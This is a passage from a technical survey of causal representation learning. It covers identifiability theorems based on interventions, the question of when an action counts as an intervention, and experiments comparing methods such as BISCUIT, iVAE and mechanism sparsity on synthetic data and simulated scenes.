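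In *Identifiability Without Gaussianity* (2026), Dobrin and Chmiel drop the Gaussian assumption and claim exact linear recovery for any distribution. Their model builds its predictions from a library of symbolic rules that must already contain a causal basis for the dynamics, so it assumes much of what the other methods are meant to learn.

Liu and colleagues' own paper dates from September 2026 and does not yet seem to have drawn a published reply or extension.

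### Planning and explaining

A planner can use a rotated state for many tasks, such as steering a robot as close as possible to a goal shown in a picture, because rotation preserves distances. But the guarantee covers only cost functions that no rotation changes, and *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) calls this a strong requirement. A few labels can help when the cost depends only on the ball. The ball's position is a fixed weighted sum of the learned coordinates, so with $K$ latent variables, $K$ labelled images in sufficiently different states determine the weights.

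Without labels, a rotated state does not support explanations in terms of single variables. In the coordinates $s$ and $d$, a torque that moves the robot by 1 changes both coordinates by 0.71, so nothing in the model shows that the torque acted on only one object. Similarly, if only $s$ were higher by 1, both the robot and the ball would move by 0.71. If someone replaced the ball with a heavier one, the mechanisms of both coordinates would change, even though only the ball had changed.

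Component-wise recovery allows all these explanations, apart from the names of the variables, but it can distort distances. Under Liu and colleagues' theorem with $\lambda > 1$, each learned coordinate is uniform between 0 and 1, so it must be the true variable's percentile, possibly reversed. For a standard Gaussian position, moving from 0 to 1 changes the learned coordinate by 0.34, while moving from 2 to 3 changes it by 0.02. A planner that minimised straight-line distance in these coordinates would treat the second move as about one-sixteenth as long as the first.

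## Theorems about labelled interventions, and when an action counts as one

The theorems so far use a log of what an agent did at each moment. A related group of theorems doesn't require an agent. These theorems use several collections of snapshots, each collected under a different experimental condition. For example, a biologist might measure thousands of untreated cells and thousands of cells exposed to each of several drugs. Every snapshot is labelled with its condition, but the label usually doesn't identify which latent variable the intervention targets.

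These theorems allow latent variables to influence one another within a snapshot, whereas the main action-based theorems exclude influences within a time step. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own independent noise, and the causal links form no loops. Take the slow camera again, which misses the moment when the robot hits the ball. Leaving out the tree, suppose

$$z_R = u_R, \qquad z_B = z_R + u_B,$$

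where both noises have variance 1. We could describe the same images by the robot's position and the gap $z_B - z_R = u_B$. These two coordinates are independent, so a model without any causal link fits perfectly. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, point out that every system of this kind has such a rival, in which the noises take the place of the variables.

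Interventions on the robot don't help here, because both models still fit if someone spreads out the robot's positions. A perfect intervention on the ball rules out the rival model, because the gap depends on the robot's position if someone puts the ball at a random spot. The theorem for iCITRIS uses the same reasoning.

A soft intervention on the ball rules out fewer alternative models. If it only increases the ball's noise, the gap stays independent of the robot, and the rival model without a link still fits. If it halves the robot's influence on the ball, that model fails. But $z_B - c\,z_R$ can still take the place of the ball's coordinate for almost any number $c$, with the robot influencing it with strength $1-c$ before the intervention and $0.5-c$ after it. We learn that the robot comes before the ball in the causal order, but we can't separate the ball from the robot.

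### One perfect intervention per variable

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) proves that the same pattern holds for systems of any size if the causal relations and the observation function are linear. One dataset without interventions and one perfect intervention on each of the $d$ latent variables are necessary and sufficient to determine the variables and the causal graph up to order and units. Soft interventions that change the strength of the causal links determine only which variables come before which.

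They also show that $d$ interventions are necessary in the worst case. If one variable has no intervention, some different systems are indistinguishable. When sensors record the variables directly, $d-1$ interventions are enough, one fewer than when the variables are hidden.

Their proof uses the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. In the true coordinates, with the robot first, the precision matrices in our example are

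$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \begin{bmatrix} 5 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The first matrix is for no intervention, the second is for an intervention that cuts the variance of the robot's position to 1/4, and the third is for a ball placed at random with variance 1. Subtracting the first matrix from the second leaves a single nonzero entry, so the difference has rank 1. Subtracting it from the third leaves a matrix of rank 2. In general, the rank is 1 if the target has no causes and 2 if it has some. A linear camera doesn't change these ranks, so we can compute them from pixels and find an intervention on a variable without causes. The rank-one difference also gives the weighted sum of pixels that tracks this variable. The algorithm then moves down the causal order. It doesn't require the intervention targets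 as input, and it works with Gaussian noise because it uses only variances and covariances.

### Holding a variable still

In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem in which the observation function may be a polynomial. They use do-interventions, a special kind of perfect intervention that fixes a variable at a constant.

If the true and learned observation functions are both polynomials of the same degree, then under some regularity conditions the learned coordinates must be a linear function of the true ones plus a shift. For example, with one latent variable $z$ and degree two, both $\hat z$ and $\hat z^2$ must be polynomials of degree at most two in $z$. If $\hat z$ contained a $z^2$ term, $\hat z^2$ would contain a $z^4$ term, so $\hat z$ must be a linear function of $z$ plus a shift.

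Suppose someone clamps the ball at an unknown spot while everything else keeps moving. We require one learned coordinate to be constant across the data recorded during the clamp. That coordinate is a weighted sum of the true variables. Every variable except the ball varies freely, so the weights on those variables must be zero. One do-intervention on each variable therefore recovers all the variables up to order, shift and scale.

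The theorem makes no assumption about the causal graph, which may even contain loops. The proof requires one variable to stay fixed while the others vary in every direction, and this can happen without an intervention. Ahuja and colleagues note that a selection of ordinary images with the same background colour satisfies this condition. An agent that always stops the robot when it holds the ball would violate the condition.

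An imperfect intervention can also work if the range of values the target can take no longer depends on the target's causes. A weaker push from the robot may be enough if the ball can end up anywhere in its box regardless of where the robot is. If the target's range is independent of only some of the other variables, recovery is partial.

The mapping from latent variables to camera images is usually not polynomial. For general smooth observation functions, Ahuja and colleagues prove that the latent variables can be approximately recovered from many do-interventions per variable, each setting the variable to a different constant. In their experiments on rendered images of two balls, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was between 0.33 and 0.43 with one intervention per variable, and between 0.77 and 0.88 with five.

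### Arbitrary mechanisms and cameras

Von Kügelgen and colleagues drop the restrictions on the form of the mechanisms and require only that the observation function be smooth and invertible. The number of latent variables must be known, and influences along different causal paths must not cancel exactly. For two variables, one collection without interventions and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough. This result also needs a genericity condition, which excludes coincidences between the ordinary mechanisms and the ones that replace them under intervention. Without it, a false model could assign the interventions to the wrong variables.

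For more variables, their theorem uses two different perfect interventions on each one. Suppose the first gives variable $i$ the distribution $q_1$ and the second gives it $q_2$. If we compare the probabilities of the same image $x$ under the two conditions, everything else cancels:

$$\log p^{(1)}(x) - \log p^{(2)}(x) = \log q_1(z_i) - \log q_2(z_i).$$

For example, suppose someone places the ball by drawing its position from a Gaussian with variance 1, whose mean is 1 under the first condition and 0 under the second. The difference between the two log densities is $z_B - \tfrac12$, which gives the ball's position wherever the robot is. With only one intervention, we would have to compare it with the ball's ordinary mechanism, which depends on the robot, so the difference would involve both positions.

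To use this equation, the learning algorithm has to know which two conditions share a target. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves that for single-variable interventions, knowing which ones share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to the numbering of the variables. The general theorem therefore effectively requires known targets.

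### Pairs with the same noise

*Weakly Supervised Causal Representation Learning* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) uses pairs of images instead of separate collections. Each pair shows one situation before and after a perfect intervention on a single, unknown variable. The noise of every other variable is the same in both images. Suppose the robot is at 2 and the ball at 2.5, so the ball's noise is 0.5. If the intervention moves the robot to 5, the ball must be at 5.5 in the second image. If it moves the ball to 4, the robot stays at exactly 2. These exact matches provide more information than a comparison of two distributions.

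With interventions on every variable, this is enough to recover the causal graph and, component-wise, the variables, provided that the observation function is smooth and invertible, the graph has no loops, and each variable is an invertible function of its noise when its causes are fixed. But the pairs are counterfactual data, meaning they show what would have happened if one thing had been different and all the chance events had turned out the same. Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider such data harder to obtain than separate collections.

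### What an agent would have to do

The table translates the four results into tasks for an agent.

| Result | Observation function | Task for each variable |
|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | linear, with linear causal relations | set it at random, regardless of its causes |
| Ahuja and colleagues | polynomial | hold it still while everything else varies |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | smooth and invertible | set it at random in two different ways, and record that both have the same target |
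| Brehmer and colleagues | smooth and invertible | reset the world, change this variable and repeat all other chance events |

The agent has to do this for every variable, so in the original scene it would have to move the tree as well. It must also leave the mechanisms of all other variables unchanged. Motor commands are usually soft interventions, so they rarely meet these demands. Repeating all the chance events is possible in a simulator with a fixed random seed, but hardly possible in a real room. Two consecutive frames of an ordinary video don't form a suitable pair, since new noise enters at every step. Drugs have similar problems. Squires and colleagues suggest cells as a possible application, where each molecule would have to completely disrupt exactly one mechanism. They don't expect all molecules to do this and propose selecting the ones that do.

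The sparsity theorems, by contrast, need only the torque log to isolate the robot. They assume that variables do not influence each other within a time step, which rules out the gap between robot and ball as an alternative variable.

### How far the demands can be relaxed

To handle more realistic data, Ng and colleagues allow interventions that may be soft and may change several variables at once, without requiring knowledge of their targets or of which interventions share a target. They recover the complete causal graph for any smooth invertible observation function, but they restrict the mechanisms. In their first theorem, each variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and these functions can't all be linear. In a second theorem, the size of the noise can depend on the causes.

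The mechanisms also have to change in enough different ways from one condition to the next. This requirement is similar to Liu and colleagues' requirement for slopes and curvatures, but extends to third derivatives. For two variables with one causal link, it takes at least eight conditions, compared with three in von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem.

The third derivatives of the log-density give the direction of the links. Suppose the ball's position is $z_B = f(z_R) + u_B$ and nothing depends on the ball. The log-density then contains $z_B$ only in the term $-(z_B - f(z_R))^2/2\sigma^2$, so its curvature in $z_B$ is constant, while its curvature in $z_R$ generally varies if $f$ is nonlinear. We can therefore recognise a variable that has no effects, remove it and repeat with the rest.

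The latent variables themselves are harder to separate. Under the theorem, a variable may stay mixed with any direct cause that also directly affects everything the variable affects. The ball affects nothing, so its learned coordinate may still contain the robot's position. The last variable in a causal chain always has this problem. More data of this kind wouldn't help, because for any smooth function $c$, $z_B - c(z_R)$ is also a function of the robot's position plus the same Gaussian noise.

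Interventions on several variables at once hinder full recovery less than soft interventions do. Ng et al.'s comparison includes two 2024 results, by Bing et al. and Varıcı et al., that recover all variables from multi-variable interventions. Both assume perfect interventions and a linear observation function.

### A correct model that mispredicts an action

All these theorems assume that each condition is an intervention of a certain kind. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) examine what it means for an action in the world to be such an intervention. They show that a model can be identified under such an assumption and still mispredict the effects of other actions.

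Their example has two Gaussian latent variables and the graph $A \to B$. Without any action, both variables have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5, so $B$ equals $A/2$ plus noise with variance 0.75. The agent can take three actions, none of which changes the variances.

| Action | Mean of $A$ | Mean of $B$ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
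| $a_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Action $a_1$ raises $A$ by 1, which raises $B$ by 0.5. Action $a_2$ removes $A$'s effect on $B$ and sets $B$'s mean to 1. Action $a_3$ raises $A$ by 1 and raises $B$ by 0.5 beyond the effect of $A$, so it changes both mechanisms.

Suppose the log contains only $a_1$, $a_2$ and periods without action, and the camera is linear. Each action is a perfect intervention on a single variable, so Jørgensen and colleagues apply the theorem of Squires and colleagues and conclude that the model is identified up to order and scale. That theorem uses only covariances, which $a_1$ doesn't change, but the conclusion still holds because the shifts in the means rule out the remaining alternatives.

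Later the agent takes action $a_3$, which gives $A$ the same distribution as $a_1$ did. If $a_3$ counts as the same intervention on $A$, the model predicts a mean of 0.5 for $B$, but the actual mean is 1. The prediction fails even though the variables, the graph, the mechanisms and the assumption about the recorded actions are all correct. Jørgensen and colleagues call a model interventionally valid if it correctly predicts the result of every action that counts as one of its interventions, which identifiability doesn't guarantee.

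### Why the obvious reply is circular

In this example, the only evidence that $a_3$ also changes $B$'s mechanism, and so is not an intervention on $A$, is that $B$ didn't behave as the model predicted. If we disqualify actions on this kind of evidence every time, no action can ever count against the model.

Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Sofia believes that $A$ causes $B$. She asks Omar to set $B$ to 5 and predicts that the distribution of $A$ will not change. Omar does something that sets $B$ to 5, but $A$ is now always 1. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on $A$ too. He keeps trying until $A$ keeps its distribution, and Sofia takes this as proof that she was right. Someone who believed that $B$ causes $A$ would have expected $A$ to change with $B$, and could have rejected the last attempt on the same grounds.

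Under Sofia's rule, an action counts as an intervention exactly when it produces the distribution the model predicts for that intervention. Every model that fits the data collected without actions is then interventionally valid, including one with the arrow reversed.

This rule is hard to avoid. Jørgensen and colleagues list four conditions that each seem reasonable:

- If an action produces the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
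- An action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions we consider.
- An action that creates dependencies which the graph forbids doesn't count as an intervention.

They prove that these four conditions together imply Sofia's rule for any action with an observable effect. Suppose an action counts as some intervention $d$. By the fourth condition, the resulting distribution is compatible with the graph, so some intervention $b$, perhaps on all variables at once, reproduces it exactly. By the first condition, the action counts as $b$. By the third, it still counts as $d$ when we consider $b$ as well. By the second, $b$ and $d$ must have the same predicted result, so the prediction for $d$ is correct.

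### Assumptions about all possible actions

To make a model testable, we have to give up at least one of the four conditions. We could count an action as an intervention on $A$ whenever it gives $A$ the specified new mechanism, whatever else it does. Action $a_3$ then refutes the model. Under this rule, a correct model cannot be refuted if every possible action changes the mechanism of only one variable. Alternatively, we could count only perfect interventions and treat any variable that still depends on its causes as untouched. A correct model then cannot be refuted if every possible action is a perfect intervention. Either assumption has to cover all actions the agent could take, including those missing from the log.

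This is a strong assumption, so Jørgensen and colleagues also consider a weaker one. Among all the actions that give $A$ the new mechanism, only the simplest counts as the intervention. If $a_1$ is simpler than $a_3$, the model remains valid. But the measure of simplicity has to come from outside the model, and whether the model is valid can depend on which measure is chosen. In one of their examples, a person walks to one of six places, three on the left and three on the right. On the left, the middle place gives a reward of −1 and the other two give 1. A model with only the side and the reward as variables predicts that going left gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is to choose one of the three places at random. If the simplest way is the shortest walk, the person always goes to the middle place and gets −1.

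The choice of variables can cause the same difficulty. In a stylised medical example from the paper, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and a heart disease score is $2\,\mathrm{LDL} - \mathrm{HDL}$ plus noise. A model fitted to data without interventions predicts that the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of total cholesterol. But adding a unit of LDL raises the score by 2, and adding a unit of HDL lowers it by 1. The scaled sum $s$ of the robot's and ball's positions has the same problem, because the effect of changing $s$ depends on which object moved.

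Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that experimental protocols and background knowledge often settle which actions count as interventions. They also name an exception, artificial neural networks, where an experimenter can directly overwrite a neuron's activation. An experimenter can likewise overwrite the ball's position in a simulator whose program stores it.

Their objection affects models of action logs less directly. Such a model predicts what happens after each recorded action, and we can test the prediction by repeating the action under similar conditions, whether or not we call it an intervention. The objection matters more when we use the model for an action that isn't in the log. If a person picks up the robot and sets it down a metre away, the model's predictions for the ball hold only if the person doesn't also nudge the ball, and the torque log contains no evidence about that.

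## Experiments on synthetic systems with known variables

The theorems assume unlimited data and a perfect fit. To find out whether a real neural network comes close, researchers usually start with systems they have written themselves. They choose the latent variables, mechanisms and observation function, generate data, and give the algorithm only the observations and actions. They then compare the learned coordinates with the true variables. They can also break one assumption while keeping the others to see what happens, which most of the theorems don't predict because they give only sufficient conditions.

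A good result on synthetic data shows that training can find the model the theorem describes. It is not evidence that a robot's log meets the theorem's conditions, because the researchers built the synthetic data to meet them.

### Ten variables behind a random network

Lachapelle and colleagues tested their sparsity limit on systems with ten latent variables and ten action components. In place of a camera, a random neural network with three hidden layers turns the latent variables into twenty observed numbers. Each dataset has a million examples, and the learned model has the correct number of latent variables from the start.

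The conditions are favourable in other ways too. Each action component takes a random value between −2 and 2, regardless of the system's state. The datasets with actions have no dynamics, so each state depends only on the latest action and noise. In the simplest dataset, variable $i$ has mean $\sin(a_i)$ and noise variance 0.0001. The action contributes a variance of about 0.59, roughly 6,000 times larger, so the action log almost determines the state, whereas a robot's torque log gives far less information about a room. However, the conference version by Lachapelle and colleagues repeated the tests at several noise levels, and the results followed the same pattern.

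The harder dataset arranges the variables in a ring, and each action affects two neighbouring variables. The action-effect graph has only 20 of the 100 possible arrows, and none of its rows contains another, so the theory predicts full recovery. The means are sums of sine waves with different frequencies, so the ratio between an action's two effects varies. With a well-chosen limit on the number of arrows, MCC was close to 1 and the graph error (the share of possible arrows that the learned graph gets wrong) was close to 0 across five random seeds.

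Lachapelle and colleagues then changed this dataset in two ways. In one variant, the means are linear in the action, so each action shifts its two targets in a fixed ratio, which violates sufficient influence. In the other, sufficient influence holds, but the noise variance also depends on the action. For both variants, the table gives MCC and $R$, which measures whether the information is present at all.

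| Method | Fixed ratio: MCC | Fixed ratio: $R$ | Changing variance: MCC | Changing variance: $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on arrows | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Same model without the limit | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| iVAE | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Untrained encoder | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

TCVAE is a variational autoencoder that penalises dependence among its coordinates and ignores the actions. iVAE, the method of Khemakhem and colleagues, uses the actions. An encoder trained directly on the true variables scored 1.0 throughout, so the network is flexible enough for the task.

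The untrained encoder has an MCC of 0.37, which is a baseline for the other scores. The trained models without a limit retain nearly all the information but mix the variables, as a rotation would. iVAE received the same action log as the model with the limit, so the log alone was not enough to separate the variables. Khemakhem and colleagues' theory predicts this mixing on the fixed-ratio data, because a rotation always remains undetermined when only the means change. In the other variant, the means and variances both change, apparently in enough different ways for their theorem to apply. iVAE still scored only 0.59 there, which is possible because identifiability doesn't guarantee that training finds the right model.

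The model with the limit had an MCC of 0.98 on the changing-variance data and got only about 3 of 100 arrows wrong. It did this well even though its mechanisms assume constant variance, which ruled out the perfect fit that the theorem requires.

### What a fixed ratio costs

In the fixed-ratio variant, the limit still raised MCC from 0.62 to 0.86 and cut the graph error from 0.80 to 0.13. (A model that keeps all 100 arrows when 20 are real has an error of 0.80.) This is well short of full recovery, and a simplified version of the ring illustrates one reason. Suppose every action pushes one variable by 2 and the next by 1. Since the noise has equal variance in all directions, we can rotate the coordinates freely, and one rotation changes the pushes to 1 and 2. The rotated model has the same 20 arrows and fits the data equally well, so no limit on the number of arrows can rule it out, but no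 true variable has a weight above about 0.75 in any of its coordinates.

Lachapelle and colleagues ran a similar comparison on datasets without actions, where the algorithm has to rely on sparse links over time. With linear dynamics, the limit did not improve MCC at all. Two methods that use time but learn no graph, SlowVAE and PCL, scored higher, although SlowVAE's settings were chosen to maximise MCC. The same violation therefore reduced accuracy somewhat when the algorithm could use recorded actions, but removed the entire gain when it had only the past values of the hidden variables.

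### When the graph permits only partial recovery

MCC penalizes all mixing of variables, including mixing that the theory predicts. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore introduced a third score, $R_{\mathrm{con}}$. Like $R$, it measures how well linear regression predicts each true variable from the learned coordinates, but the regression uses only the coordinates on which the theory allows that variable to depend. $R_{\mathrm{con}}$ always lies between MCC and $R$. If it equals $R$, all the remaining mixing is of the kind the theory allows.

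They applied it to random graphs in which each possible arrow is present with probability $p$. For action graphs we can work out how much mixing to expect. Variable $i$ may depend on another variable's coordinate unless some action affects $i$ but not the other variable. Each of the ten actions does this with probability $p(1-p)$, so the dependence is permitted with probability

$$\big(1 - p(1-p)\big)^{10}.$$

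Of the 90 ordered pairs of variables, about 5 should be permitted dependencies at $p = 0.5$, and about 35 at $p = 0.1$ or $p = 0.9$. A very sparse action graph is therefore as bad as a very dense one. It leaves many variables with no action or with the same single action. MCC was indeed lower in the experiments when the graph permitted more mixing.

$R$ also fell for the sparsest action graphs, so those models had lost information as well as mixing it. Lachapelle and colleagues suspect that the cause is variables that no action affects. At $p = 0.1$, that would be three or four of the ten. With no dynamics, such a variable varies only through its own small noise, which has the same standard deviation as the observation noise.

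Links over time behave differently because every variable influences its own next value, and the theory compares both what influences each variable and what it influences. At $p = 0.1$ the theory permits almost no mixing, and the limit raised $R_{\mathrm{con}}$ from 0.66 to 1.0, with a graph error of 0.01. At $p = 0.9$ the theory permits about 16 dependencies between different variables, and MCC was 0.58, $R_{\mathrm{con}}$ 0.63 and $R$ 0.98 both with and without the limit.

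The gap between 0.63 and 0.98 means that the learned models mixed the variables in ways the theorem rules out, so they did not achieve the partial recovery it guarantees. The graph error was 0.20, whereas keeping every arrow would have given an error of only about 0.09, since nine of the 100 possible arrows are missing on average. The search evidently failed to find those few missing arrows, and the theorem's guarantee depends on them.

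### Choosing the limit without the true variables

These results depend on choosing the limit well, but researchers can't compute MCC outside a simulation to guide that choice. Goodness of fit doesn't help much either, because a tighter limit usually worsens the fit while separating the variables.

This problem predates the method. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) reported that the random seed alone had a large effect, so a lucky run with bad settings could beat an unlucky run with good ones. None of the label-free scores it examined seemed useful for choosing a model. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that using the true variables to find one good combination of settings and seed proves only that a good model exists, and a user without those variables still can't find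 it.

Duan, Matthey, Saraiva and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed a way round this called unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR). The method is to train several models with the same settings but different random seeds, then measure how similar their representations are. As *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) explains, UDR assumes that separated representations resemble each other, apart from order and sign, while mixed ones differ from run to run. This makes sense for rotations, because if every rotation fits equally well, there is little reason for two runs to end at the same one. On 5,400 models from six classes, Duan and colleagues found UDR performed about as well as selection methods that use labels.

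Lachapelle and colleagues computed the MCC between every pair of runs and used the median as their measure of agreement. In three of their four main datasets, the limit with the highest agreement also had the lowest graph error, and in the fourth it was still better than no limit. On one of the datasets without actions, however, agreement stopped tracking MCC when the limit was very tight and the models had fewer than ten arrows for ten variables. They therefore exclude such graphs before ranking the rest, which requires knowing the number of latent variables.

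Comparing runs also can't reveal an error that all runs share. On the conveyor belt that moves the robot and the ball by the same distance, the sparsest model uses the scaled sum and difference of their positions. If every run found that model, it would get a high UDR score.

### Five action settings where the theorem asks for eleven

Liu and colleagues tested another assumption, that actions change the mechanisms in enough different ways. Their systems have five to ten latent variables. Each variable keeps 60% of its previous value and may also respond to up to two other variables, with a strength that depends on the action. Half of the action components change the means and half change the variances. The action stays fixed for an episode of 2,000 samples, so the algorithm gets data on each action in many states.

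The experiments compute MCC with rank correlations, so a learned coordinate that is the cube of a true variable scores 1 instead of 0.77. When all assumptions were met, MCC was about 0.90 to 0.96 for five to ten variables. Two other joint-embedding models, which predict the next representation but lack the action-dependent Gaussian mechanisms, scored much lower.

In the test of action variety, the system has five latent variables, so Assumption 3.2 requires $2 \times 5 + 1 = 11$ action settings.

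| Action settings | MCC |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.857 |
| 50 | 0.959 |

The improvement levelled off gradually between these two values. The theorem requires a matrix of slopes and curvatures with ten independent columns, and five settings provide only four. Five is also one fewer than the six settings that suffice when only the variances of Gaussian variables change. An MCC of 0.857 is surprisingly high for a case that neither theorem covers.

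Part of the explanation may be the design of the model. The true links over time contain no loops, and the learned model numbers its coordinates so that each one can depend only on itself and on earlier coordinates. Liu and colleagues rightly point out that the numbering is arbitrary. But the absence of loops is real information, and their theorem doesn't use it. Take two variables that each keep 60% of their value, where the first also influences the second with strength 0.5. In the scaled sum $s$ and difference $d$, the dynamics become

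$$s^t = 0.85\,s^{t-1} + 0.25\,d^{t-1} + \dots, \qquad d^t = -0.25\,s^{t-1} + 0.35\,d^{t-1} + \dots,$$

with noise in place of the dots. Now each variable influences the other, which the learned model can't represent in either order. The restriction rules out this rotation without any variation in the actions.

The amount of data is another possible factor. If each setting had the usual 2,000 samples, the run with fifty settings used ten times as much data as the run with five. Liu and colleagues don't report a run with the total held constant, so we can't attribute the whole rise from 0.857 to 0.959 to the variety of actions.

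The same caution applies when Liu and colleagues let actions change only the means or only the variances. Either restriction makes the matrix singular no matter how many settings there are, so Assumption 3.2 fails completely. Recovery got worse at every number of latent variables, which supports the idea that both kinds of change help. But they describe a decline, and the one-way links may again account for some of the recovery that remained.

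The results were sensitive to the weight $\alpha$, which sets the balance between prediction and spread. MCC was low for all values below 0.50, peaked at 0.948 near 0.51 and then declined slowly. The paper's default of 0.51 is at this peak, which can't be found without knowing the true variables. Liu and colleagues kept the same value in their later experiments with images, which suggests that it carries over to some extent, but a user who started slightly too low would get a poor representation without any obvious warning.

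### Losing information and losing the means to separate it

The largest measured drop in MCC, from 0.958 to 0.531, came from changing the observation function. Liu and colleagues removed observed coordinates step by step, so that different states began to look the same. Changing the shape of the noise had a much smaller effect. Replacing Gaussian noise with heavier-tailed Laplace or Student-$t$ noise made little difference, although uniform noise lowered MCC more.

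Removing coordinates causes a different failure from fixed-ratio pushes. With fixed ratios, $R$ stayed at 1.00 while MCC fell to 0.86, so a few labelled examples could in principle have undone the mixing. When coordinates are removed, labels can't restore information missing from the observation, such as the position of a hidden object. A model with memory might infer that position from earlier frames, but the encoders in these experiments see one frame at a time.

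Where the information survives, the damage from breaking an assumption depends on what else separates the true model from its alternatives. An assumption that seems harmless to break in one experiment may therefore be essential in another. Using too few action settings lowered MCC by about 0.10 in a system whose one-way links also ruled out mixtures. In a system with no recorded actions, linear dynamics made the limit on arrows ineffective.

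### Why the graph is harder to recover

Liu and colleagues also tried to recover which variables influence which over time. In a separate version of their model, they gave each possible link an adjustable gate, penalised open gates and counted a link as present if its gate stayed above a threshold. MCC remained near 0.96 at every penalty strength, but the learned graph always contained errors. The best F1 score was about 0.70. F1 combines precision (the share of learned links that are real) with recall (the share of real links that the model finds).

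With five variables in a fixed order, there are only ten candidate links, not counting each variable's influence on itself. If half are real, a model that keeps all ten already has an F1 score of 0.67. The learned graphs, by contrast, had high precision and moderate recall, so most of their links were real but many real links were missing. A penalty strong enough to remove false links probably also removes weak true ones. The number of wrong links grew as Liu and colleagues added variables.

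Slight mixing between latent variables can cause errors in the learned graph even when it barely lowers the correlation. Suppose a learned coordinate is $0.99\,z_1 + 0.14\,z_2$, where the two variables are independent and have equal variance. Its correlation with $z_1$ is 0.99, but anything that affects only $z_2$ also moves this coordinate, at 14% of the original strength, and the algorithm may mistake that effect for a link. Links over time have this problem at both ends because the previous state is also in learned coordinates. Links from actions are easier to recover because the log records the actions exactly. This fits the results of Lachapelle and colleagues, whose action graphs were nearly perfect under good conditions, while the graph error in the harder datasets without actions always stayed above about 0.20.

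How much a wrong graph matters depends on the method. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues keep all candidate links in place, so separating the variables doesn't depend on finding the graph. Their version with gates learns the variables and the graph together, but the missing links had little effect on how well it recovered the variables. The sparsity approach, by contrast, relies on missing arrows to rule out mixtures. Lachapelle and colleagues suspect that errors in the graph lowered MCC in their harder datasets without actions.

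## Experiments in simulated scenes and on physical equipment

In the synthetic systems, a random network took the place of the camera. Recovering the variables is harder in rendered scenes and on physical equipment, because an important object may cover only a few pixels, and objects touch and hide one another. A simulator stores the true variables, so researchers can still measure exactly how well a method recovers them.

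Lippe and colleagues tested BISCUIT, their method for on-off effects with unknown targets, in three simulated environments. They paired each true variable with one learned coordinate and computed two scores, each averaged over the variables. The match is the $R^2$ between a variable and its paired coordinate, ideally 1. The leakage is the highest $R^2$ between the variable and any other coordinate, ideally 0. If a model rotated two independent variables by 45 degrees, both scores would be 0.5.

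The table gives match and leakage, in that order. LEAP is a method for sequences that, like iVAE, relies on varied effects.

| Method | Six tiles | Nine tiles | Fingers and cube | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISCUIT | 0.99 / 0.02 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.96 / 0.15 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.63 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.31 | 0.32 / 0.00 | 0.61 / 0.40 |
| LEAP | 0.62 / 0.36 | 0.65 / 0.35 | 0.30 / 0.00 | 0.63 / 0.45 |
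| iVAE | 0.48 / 0.23 | 0.38 / 0.23 | 0.28 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.35 |

### Coloured tiles

The first environment is a small picture divided into six or nine coloured tiles. Each tile corresponds to one latent variable, but an invertible network mixes the variables before they become colours. When a simulated arm touches a tile, the mean of that tile's variable is set to zero for that step, whatever its usual causes. The log contains only the arm's two coordinates. A program draws them at random at each step, regardless of the state, and in about 56% of steps they place the arm where it has no effect.

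BISCUIT recovered the variables almost perfectly, and its learned switches matched the true touches with an F1 score of 0.98. It did equally well when Lippe and colleagues reduced the arm's map to four regions for six variables and to five regions for nine variables, with each region affecting a different set of variables. The other methods often learned the colours instead of the variables behind them.

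The theories behind iVAE and LEAP don't cover these systems, which have Gaussian noise of constant variance. Lippe and colleagues consider the assumptions of mechanism sparsity mostly met, but the format of the log puts that method at a disadvantage. The arm's horizontal and vertical coordinates are two action components, and both help determine whether the arm touches any given tile. All rows of the action-effect graph are therefore the same, so the method can't use sparse effects of actions to separate the variables and has to rely on sparse links over time. If the log had listed the touched region as a number, each region could have had its own column in the graph.

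### Three fingers and a cube

CausalWorld is a simulator in which a three-fingered robot pushes a cube around an arena. Lippe and colleagues defined seven latent variables: the colours of the three fingertips; the friction of the floor, the stage and the cube; and the cube's state (its position, rotation and velocity together). Colours make the friction values visible. The action is 18 numbers, the angles of the nine finger joints at the current and previous steps.

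Six of the seven variables follow artificial rules that fit the theory. A fingertip gets a new random colour when it touches the cube. The floor's friction changes when all three fingers touch the floor, and the cube's friction changes when the fingers meet in the middle of the arena. In each case the new value doesn't depend on the old one. Only the cube follows simulated physics, which gives it more than two mechanisms.

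The fingers appear in the image, although the theory assumes that actions affect the image only through the latent variables. Lippe and colleagues therefore gave the joint angles to the decoder of every method, so that no latent variable had to represent them.

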